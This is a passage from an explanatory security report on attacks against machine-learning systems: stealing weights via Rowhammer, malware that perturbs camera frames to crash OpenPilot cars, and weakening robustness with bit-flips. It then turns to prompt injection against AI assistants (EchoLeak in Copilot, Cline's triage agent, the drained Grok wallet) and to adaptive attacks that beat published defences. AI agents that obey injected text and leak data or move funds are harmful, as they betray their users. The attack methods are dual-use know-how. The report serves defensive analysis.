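The October intruder took 11 days to get from LiteLLM's agent system to a malicious release. AI tools may make other attacks faster. A security fix shows what the developers changed, so an attacker can use it to find the original flaw. LiteLLM warned in 2026 that attackers with AI agents could do this before users had time to upgrade. It now sends fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry before publishing them.

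The disadvantage is that users of the public version wait longer for those fixes. If the warning is right, PyPI's exception for security fixes also matters more, because an attacker may strike while a cautious developer waits three days before installing a new version.

When break-ins become easier, so does every attack that requires one, including changing a model's weights or replacing its runtime. But criminals don't gain a new reason to want wrong answers from a model, so most of the additional intruders will probably look for credentials and computing power, as earlier ones did.

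LLMjacking could also give attackers AI models to work with, so keys stolen in one break-in may help to pay for the next.

Basic precautions can still stop an intruder early. LiteLLM could have prevented the October attack, or at least made it much harder, by revoking one key in May.

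## Break-ins that make a model easier to fool

Most of the intruders described so far could make a model fail without an adversarial example, but a break-in can also make adversarial examples work better. An intruder who changes the parameters θ can lower the model's robust accuracy. An intruder who only copies θ, or who alters pictures on their way to the model, can find or deliver perturbations that an outsider could not.

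### What stolen parameters are worth

Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSteal*, measured how much stolen parameters improve adversarial examples made with a substitute model.

An attacker can also use Rowhammer to steal a model's parameters from memory instead of changing them. Whether a weak memory cell flips depends on the bits directly above and below it. The attacker therefore puts their own data in the row with the weak cell, between rows that hold the victim's weights, and infers the neighbouring bits from whether their own bit flips.

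The victim was ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights of 8 bits each. In about ten days, the team could recover roughly 90% of the top bits, which matter most. Collecting the lower bits as well took 17 days. Each known bit narrows the range of a weight's possible values, so the team trained a substitute model with a penalty that pulled every partly known weight towards the middle of its range. They used only about 8% of the original training images.

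They then ran projected gradient descent on the substitute, with ε at about 8/255, and fed the resulting images to the victim model. The table gives the victim model's accuracy on those images, so a lower figure means a more effective attack.

| Victim and data | Clean accuracy | Attacker knows only the architecture | Attacker has stolen bits | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.16% | 62.58% | 1.89% | 0% |
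| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 62.08% | 17.20% | 4.63% |
| ResNeXt-50, CIFAR-100 | 69.70% | 42.70% | 6.61% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, German road signs | 99.05% | 68.28% | 43.50% | 4.32% |

The white-box attack shows that the first model's robust accuracy at this ε was already 0% before the theft. The model got 62.58% of the pictures right against the weaker attacker because that attacker didn't know which changes to the pictures would fool it.

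The road-sign result is odd because even the substitute built without stolen bits gave the same answer as the victim on 98% of ordinary signs, yet its adversarial examples mostly failed to fool the victim. Two models can agree on almost every clean picture and still have different weak points. Rakin and colleagues attribute the failure to the larger pictures, which give the attack more directions to search.

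The comparison probably overstates how much stealing the parameters helps, because the attacker who knew only the architecture had little training data and never queried the victim model. Black-box methods that query the victim would have narrowed the gap. Stolen parameters help most when an attacker can't try many inputs and read the scores. They help less against a model with high robust accuracy, which has fewer damaging perturbations to find.

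The experiment also used a desktop computer with DDR3, an old type of memory. On a vulnerable graphics card, an attacker may not need a substitute. Lin and colleagues used GPUBreach to copy a language model's weights directly from GPU memory.

### Malware between the camera and the model

Malware that alters the video after the camera has recorded it avoids the changes in distance, angle and light that make stickers unreliable. It can compute a new perturbation for each frame and control the exact pixel values the model receives.

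In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), Zhou, Chen and colleagues used this idea to cause collisions. They attacked OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, which owners can add to more than 250 car models. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. OpenPilot's neural network estimates that vehicle's distance and speed from camera pictures, and other software uses the estimates to speed up or slow down.

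They assumed that the attacker knew the system's design in full and had put malware on the car, for example through a malicious software update. The malware intercepts each frame before the model receives it. Making the vehicle ahead disappear, or changing its label, would not necessarily make the car accelerate, so the malware makes the vehicle look further away than it is. It searches for a perturbation Δ that minimises

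−∇g(d) + λ‖Δ‖,

where g is a smooth curve fitted to the model's predictions of the distance d, and ∇g is its slope. Lowering the first term makes the predicted distance grow faster, or shrink more slowly. Using the slope instead of the distance avoids a sudden jump that a monitoring program might notice. The second term keeps the perturbation faint, and λ sets how much that matters.

The malware changes only pixels inside a box around the vehicle ahead, and only those that most affect the predicted distance. It also keeps the changes within the range that the car's software treats as ordinary sensor noise.

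The camera delivers 20 frames a second, so the malware has 50 milliseconds for each perturbation, which is too short to start a search from scratch. It takes the previous frame's perturbation, moves it to follow the vehicle across the picture, enlarges it as the vehicle gets closer, and continues the search from there.

The malware also waits to act until the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and headway has fallen below a safe limit of two or three seconds. In that situation, any acceleration is likely to cause a crash. Headway is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, so at 60 miles per hour a headway of two seconds is about 54 metres.

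### Results in the simulator and on a real car

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on OpenPilot in CARLA, a driving simulator. In four variations of the scenario, the car started at 60 miles per hour, 75 metres behind a slower vehicle. With no safety systems and no driver, the attack caused a collision in all 1,000 simulations. Random changes to the same area of the picture caused collisions in 0.7% of simulations, and a version of projected gradient descent limited to five steps per frame caused them in 53.4%. The full method caused collisions in only 3.5% when it started at random times, so the timing mattered at least as much as the perturbation.

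The attack kept its 100% success rate in rain, sunshine, cloud and sunset, and at four camera heights. It changed no pixel value by more than 1.5% of the full range, about half the limit (ε = 8/255) common in laboratory tests.

The team also put the malware on a Lexus fitted with OpenPilot. For safety, the vehicle in front was a plastic-pipe frame with a picture of a car's rear on it, pulled by two small robots. The Lexus recognised the fake car, slowed down and followed it at about 5 miles per hour when there was no attack, but drove into it during the attack. The emergency system gave a warning 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the impact, less than the 2.5 seconds the researchers take as a driver's average reaction time.

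### Emergency brakes and attentive drivers

Laboratory tests of attacks often leave out the protections that real cars have, so Zhou and colleagues added them to the simulator: collision warnings, automatic emergency braking, limits on acceleration, and a simulated driver who reacts 2.5 seconds after noticing a problem.

With everything except emergency braking switched on, the attack still caused a collision in 82.6% of simulations. Adding emergency braking that used the same altered video did not change that rate. When the emergency braking had its own unaltered camera, the collision rate fell to 48.7%. With this setup, the brakes came on in every simulation, but often too late, because the car had closed the gap gradually.

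The simulated driver was less alert than the researchers suggest. By default, it noticed the perturbation only if pixels changed by more than 15% on average, ten times the largest change the attack made to any pixel. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 1%, the attack's success rate fell to 20.4%, and at 0.5% it fell to zero. The perturbation is still probably invisible to most people. In a separate study, the researchers showed 30 people the altered video on the car's screen, and none wanted to take over the driving at the setting used in the main tests.

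A driver can see the real car getting closer through the windscreen without noticing the perturbation, because the malware alters only the digital picture. The simulated driver considered the following distance unsafe only when it was less than about one vehicle length. If one car is doing 60 miles per hour and the other 35, the gap shrinks by that length in less than half a second, so this rule could hardly ever help. A driver who is watching the road would often brake sooner, so 82.6% is a better estimate for a driver who isn't.

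### Does the malware need an adversarial example?

Malware that controls the video computer might be able to tell the car to accelerate directly. Zhou and colleagues tested this with commands that stayed within the safety limits. Without emergency braking, the commands succeeded in 81.9% of simulations, about as often as the perturbation. When the car had emergency braking that used the same camera as the cruise control, the commands succeeded in only 20.3%, while the perturbation still succeeded in 82.6%. The perturbation gave both systems a wrong distance, but the brakes still had the correct distance when the attack used only false commands.

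This is an advantage over false commands, but a weaker one over other ways of giving a false distance. The simulated emergency brakes used the same distance estimate as the cruise control, so malware on that computer could presumably deceive both by overwriting the estimate with a slowly growing error, without using gradients. The researchers tested an attack on the model's output, but it caused a more abrupt change that would be easier to notice. A perturbation is more clearly necessary for an attacker who can reach only the camera's connection.

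Replacing the whole video, as in the attacks with false scans and stop signs, worked less well here. When the team played back seven seconds of recorded driving, the lane markings didn't line up with the real ones, and in 72.6% of simulations the car drifted into the next lane without hitting anything. A carefully matched recording caused a collision 95.1% of the time, but a simulated driver who started reacting as soon as the recording began prevented every one. (The driver in the main tests got no such head start.)

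Ordinary filters that compress each frame or reduce its number of colours could stop the attack, but only at settings that also made the car crash on unaltered video. Adding radar reduced the error but did not prevent the collision, because the software takes a weighted average of the camera and radar readings. With equal weights, a 15-metre camera error would still leave an error of 7.5 metres.

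However, a more robust model should help against this attack. The malware makes only a small perturbation to the picture, unlike a false tumour in a scan, and adversarial training prepares a model for small perturbations. Zhou and colleagues left that defence for later work. They also tested only one driver-assistance system, and it is unclear how closed systems such as Tesla's would respond.

### One perturbation for every picture

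Computing a new perturbation for each frame requires a fast processor. A universal perturbation removes this requirement because the attacker computes it once, in advance, and adds it to every frame.

The linear model from the start of this report shows why such a thing can exist. Its weights are (2, 1, 0), and the perturbation that lowers its score most is (−ε, −ε, 0), whatever the input is. It takes 3ε off every score. In a deep neural network, the best direction varies from picture to picture, so the attacker looks for a compromise δ that maximises

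the average over i of J(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with every |δⱼ| ≤ ε.

Here the xᵢ are sample pictures, the yᵢ are their correct labels, and J is the loss. The attacker goes through the pictures repeatedly, adjusts δ a little for each one, and cuts it back whenever it exceeds the limit.

In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared perturbations computed separately for each photograph with universal ones, which are computed once and applied to any photograph. They scored object detectors by mean average precision, a measure of how accurately a detector finds and labels objects. A compact version of the detector YOLOv3 scored 72.51% on ordinary photographs, 0.58% with a separate perturbation for each photograph, and 20.44% with a universal one. Another detector, SSD512, fell from 79.83% to 46.17% under a universal perturbation. For the compact YOLOv3, the universal perturbation took eight hours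 to compute but about 1.4 milliseconds to apply, compared with 370 milliseconds to attack one photograph individually. On their hardware, only the universal version would have been fast enough to attack 20 frames a second.

An attacker can apply an adversarial perturbation without breaking into the computer that runs the model. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, built a small device that sits on the cable between a USB camera and that computer. It adds the perturbation to each frame and passes the altered frame on as though it came straight from the camera. The perturbation stays at the same pixels whichever way the camera points, so it doesn't shrink or tilt as a printed pattern would.

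Wu and colleagues computed a perturbation to make a YOLO detector report objects that weren't there. They used 30 seconds of video from one CARLA map, then tested the perturbation on that map and six others, with different roads, weather and times of day. The detector reported an average of 346 objects per frame on the original map and between 25 and 100 on the others, so the perturbation was less effective on the new maps but still worked.

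At most 11% of the reported objects on any map matched what the detector found in the unaltered video. The share could be this low even if the detector still found every real car, because hundreds of false objects would far outnumber the real ones. A driving system might brake for all the false objects, which would be a different danger from missing real cars.

The authentication codes described earlier would expose a device on the cable, because it doesn't have the camera's key. Wu and colleagues also raise the possibility of a dishonest camera maker. The codes would not help in that case, because the camera itself could add the perturbation before authenticating the frame.

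Other defences work on the picture just before it enters the model. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) proposed a second neural network that cleans each picture and a detector that checks how much cleaning the picture needed. Malware deeper in the system can get past such a check. In *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021), Sadi, Talukder and colleagues simulated an attack that adds the perturbation inside the AI accelerator, the chip that does the model's arithmetic, so the picture is still clean when the detector examines it.

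### Raising a weight that clean inputs never use

These attacks leave the model unchanged, but an intruder who can write to its parameters θ can make it easier to fool. The linear example shows how an ordinary accuracy test could miss this change.

Suppose an intruder raises the third weight from 0 to 4, so the weights become (2, 1, 4). The input (1, 1, 0) still scores 3, because its third value is zero. But the worst-case score was 3 − 3ε, and it is now

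3 − ε × (|2| + |1| + |4|) = 3 − 7ε.

At ε = 0.5, the worst-case score falls from 1.5 to −0.5. The perturbed input (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) produces the new score, 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5. If the unperturbed input is the only test input, clean accuracy stays at 100% while robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 drops from 100% to 0%. The smallest perturbation that can fool the model shrinks from 1 to about 0.43.

The same trick works with more inputs. If the intruder changes the weights by Δw, the score of a clean input x changes by Δw · x. The intruder wants to keep this change close to zero for all ordinary inputs while making the sum of the weights' absolute values as large as possible. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, many pixels near the edge are nearly always blank, so enlarging their weights has little effect on clean accuracy. Unlike a trojan, which responds to one chosen trigger, a change like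 this helps anyone who attacks the model with small perturbations.

### Experiments on weakened models

There is little experimental evidence that an attacker who breaks into a system can make its deep neural network easier to fool. In the most direct test, *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021) tried to undo adversarial training by flipping bits in a model's weights.

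They computed two gradients for each bit, one for a measure of robustness and one for the ordinary loss on clean pictures. A bit was a candidate only if flipping it was expected to lower both robustness and the loss. They repeatedly picked the candidates with the most effect, and stopped when robustness had fallen far enough or clean accuracy had dropped too much. They simulated the flips on 8-bit weights.

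| Model and data | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy before and after | Robustness score of an ordinary model | Score after adversarial training | Score after the flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-3, MNIST | 30 | 99.12% / 98.44% | 0.154 | 0.591 | 0.237 |
| FCN-2, MNIST | 49 | 89.35% / 88.95% | 0.081 | 0.716 | 0.194 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 71 | 79.83% / 78.90% | 0.163 | 0.504 | 0.201 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 101 | 72.63% / 72.00% | 0.096 | 0.683 | 0.196 |

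Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case, a loss few owners would notice. The flips removed 81% to 89% of the gain in robustness score from adversarial training.

Ghavami and colleagues define that score as the gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and in its second choice, divided by the size of the input and averaged over the data, so it differs from robust accuracy. They reason that a model with a narrow gap is easier to push into a different answer. This is often true, but the linear model shows that a narrower gap can come with more robustness and a wider gap with less.

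With weights (2, 1, 0), the score of 3 gives a confidence gap of about 0.91 between the two classes, using the standard conversion from scores to probabilities. Halving every weight lowers the score to 1.5 and the gap to about 0.64, but the worst-case score becomes 1.5 − 1.5ε, which still reaches zero at ε = 1, so robust accuracy is the same at every ε. Raising the third weight to 4 instead leaves the gap at 0.91, but robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 falls sharply. A fall in the confidence gap is therefore only indirect evidence of a fall in robust accuracy.

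Ghavami and colleagues also show pictures that LeNet-5 misclassified after much smaller perturbations than it took before the flips. These examples support their conclusion more directly, but a few pictures can't replace a measurement. A convincing test would be to run a strong white-box attack on the same model before and after the flips, at a fixed ε, and report both accuracies. The models were also small, even for 2021.

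An attacker would struggle to produce these flips with Rowhammer, because dozens of the chosen bits would have to be in weak memory cells. Malware with permission to write to the model's memory could easily make the same changes, since 101 altered bits affect at most 101 weights.

Such an intruder could instead plant a trojan, which gives more control over the wrong answer. Ghavami and colleagues argue that their attack is harder to spot because the attacker can use faint perturbations, while the trigger of a bit-flip trojan is visible to people. An investigator may also not suspect tampering in a weakened model, since most models are easy to fool anyway. But an attacker who weakens a model still has to compute an adversarial example and get it to the model every time. A hash check would reveal either kind of tampering.

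It is unclear whether adversarially trained models withstand accidental or deliberate changes to their parameters better than ordinary models do. Adversarial training prepares a model for changes to its input, so there is no particular reason to expect it to protect against changes to the parameters. A model with a wider safety margin might survive a small fault that would cause a weaker one to fail. But it also has more robustness to lose, and an owner who measured robustness only before deployment would keep relying on the outdated measurement.

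## Prompt injection in AI assistants

An adversarial example on its own makes a model give a wrong answer but does not affect the rest of the computer. However, many language models now work as assistants that can open files, send messages or run commands for their users. An attacker who controls some of the text an assistant receives may be able to make it do these things, and so cause a data breach without first breaking into a computer.

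### How text becomes an instruction

A language model receives its input as one text, called a prompt. An assistant's software usually builds the prompt from the developer's instructions s, the user's request u and any documents d that it has fetched to help with the request:

x = s + u + d,

where the plus sign means putting one text after another. The model computes f(x; θ), a probability for every token that could come next. It writes one token, adds it to x and repeats the process. If the output includes a request to use a tool, such as a search of the user's files, the software carries it out.

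In prompt injection, an attacker writes part of x so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The attack is indirect if the attacker never uses the assistant and only writes something that ends up in d. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate can add hidden text instructing the model to approve their CV.

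### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Before answering a question, it searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant material. Although only employees can use a company's Copilot, anyone can email an employee, and the search may put that email in the same prompt as confidential files.

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found a prompt injection attack on Copilot, which they named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attacker only has to send an employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, its search may retrieve the email along with internal documents. The email instructs the model to put the most sensitive information in the prompt into the web address of an image. The program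 displaying the answer automatically requests that image, which sends the address and the data in it to the attacker's server.

Three safeguards should have prevented this. A classifier looked for prompt injection, but the researchers wrote the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from anywhere.

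Copilot could search everything the employee had permission to open, but its answers could leak only what was already in the prompt, such as retrieved files and the earlier conversation.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming messages, and customers can reportedly stop it from using outside messages in some situations. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

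EchoLeak demonstrated that prompt injection could steal data from a working product. Reddy and Gujral overstate this when they call it the first known case of attackers doing so, because their own timeline contains no actual theft. Willison (2025) had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products, but those relied on someone clicking a link. EchoLeak needed no click, though the employee still had to ask a question that brought up the researchers' email. They made this more likely by covering many office topics in one long message.

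A model can still follow instructions in an email after one route for leaking data is closed, so attackers can look for another route. Willison (2026) describes a similar flaw in Superhuman's email assistant, which sent the contents of dozens of private emails to a Google Form. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw, which attackers could exploit with a crafted web link until Microsoft patched it in August 2026.

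### Attacks with real effects

Prompt injection probably led to an unauthorised software release in February 2026. Cline, which makes an AI assistant for programmers, used an AI agent to sort bug reports and requests posted on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one, and the agent could run commands on a temporary machine. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" (the ability to run commands).

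The agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the system that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly build to use them, and steal the tokens that Cline used to publish software. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January, but Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also tried to revoke the exposed tokens, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one working.

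On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on users' computers. The release was available for about eight hours. The damage was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found no malicious code in the release. However, the intruder could have installed malware the same way.

Cline doesn't say how the intruder got the token. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a GitHub post with a prompt injection in its title.

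Other attackers have used prompt injection to try to steal money. In May 2026, someone sent an instruction in Morse code to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and got a connected agent to transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). About 80% of it was later returned. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). There is much less evidence of criminals using gradient-based adversarial examples, perhaps because writing a persuasive message takes no mathematics and can make money directly.

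### Comparison with adversarial examples

Prompt injection and adversarial examples both work through the input x and leave the parameters θ and the program unchanged, so a hash check would not detect them. Verifying the text's source may not help either. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned text telling AI agents to hand over their operating instructions and details of the user's computer. The developer who noticed this found that the connection had a valid certificate. No agent is known to have complied. Alibaba Cloud said the text was a measure against automated abuse and that the company would stop sending such prompts.

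An adversarial example usually has to stay within ε of an ordinary input, because a larger change might alter the right answer. Injected text has no such limit, so it can run to several pages and may be visible to anyone. Whether a sentence is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, since a manager's genuine email may also ask the reader to collect confidential files.

Robust accuracy has no exact counterpart in prompt injection. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wants. An assistant can interpret an injected sentence correctly and still go wrong by acting on it, whereas a classifier that labels a stop sign "Speed Limit 45" has misread the picture.

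Gradients are also less useful for text, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't move a word slightly in the direction of the gradient. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that one well-known gradient method takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find a string of 20 tokens. Many black-box attacks on image classifiers take fewer than 1,000. People who experiment with the wording by hand often do better than gradient methods.

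### Comparison with code injection

Vulnerability databases classify EchoLeak as a form of code injection, in which a program treats data as instructions. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists it as command injection. Microsoft's record, reproduced by GCVE as updated in February 2026, uses the broader category "injection". The malformed picture that gave researchers control of a computer exploited a similar flaw.

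The best-known kind of injection attack is SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can type something that the database treats as part of the command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database treats the text only as data.

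David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. A language model predicts the next token from all the text before it, and nothing in that calculation enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Developers can put markers around untrusted text or train the model to ignore commands inside it. But the model's response to those markers is learned, so it can fail on unusual inputs.

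David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of expecting to eliminate them. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a wave of breaches similar to the one from SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described it, and became rare only after many breaches.

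This is a good account of how current models handle text, but it doesn't rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart. Part of EchoLeak was also an ordinary injection flaw, which programmers know how to prevent. The program displaying Copilot's answer treated the attacker's link as an instruction to fetch an image.

### Training models to resist

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences in October 2025. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. The researchers who created the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but had tested them on fixed lists of known attacks or with methods not designed to beat that particular defence.

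An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. In one version, a language model writes several candidate texts, and the researchers try each on the defended system and score the results. The language model then rewrites the most successful texts, and the cycle repeats. The table shows the results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
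|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
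| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

On a fixed set of attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of test cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case.

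These rates assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and feedback, including the detector's confidence score. An attacker emailing a stranger's Copilot wouldn't see that score, though they could practise on their own copy. The tests also used older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed against the models companies sell now.

Even a low success rate may not protect a user for long. If each email has an independent 2% chance of working, an attacker who sends 50 has a chance of

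1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

that at least one will work. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from failures may do better than this.

The results are stronger evidence against training on fixed lists of attacks than against training in general. Adversarial training, which keeps searching for new attacks, makes image classifiers more robust, but doing the same for text would take far more computation if each search needs hundreds of thousands of queries. Detectors and training can still stop careless attackers, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as part of a larger defence.

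### Limiting what an assistant may do

David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the assistant has, and to enforce limits with ordinary software that doesn't rely on the model's judgement. One simple rule is that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. If A(p) is the set of actions that person p may take, the assistant may then take only the actions in

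A(user) ∩ A(author of d),

the ones that both people could take themselves. A stranger can't open a company's files, so Copilot couldn't open them either while the stranger's email was in its prompt. This would have blocked EchoLeak, as long as confidential material from earlier requests was not still in the prompt. But it would also stop Copilot from comparing a customer's email with the company's copy of the contract, which is the kind of work people want an assistant to do.

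A less restrictive approach is to avoid what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents data theft, but not every kind of harm. The thief who emptied the Grok wallet needed no private data, only an agent that could transfer money. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first unlocked the transfer tools by sending the wallet a digital gift. Developers therefore must also stop outsiders from changing an assistant's permissions.

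Limits like these are probably a better main defence than training, because rewording an attack can't give an assistant a permission it doesn't have. Developers can still get these limits wrong. Cline's agent had only read access to the code but could reach the release system through the shared cache, and Copilot's list of approved sites included one that would fetch pages from anywhere. But these are ordinary software mistakes that developers can correct, unlike a model's tendency to follow instructions in its input. Cline has removed the agent and plans to give any future ones read-only tasks and no ability to run commands.

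Limits on tools help less when the attacker only wants to change the model's answer. A model that can only score CVs can still give a dishonest candidate the highest score. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.
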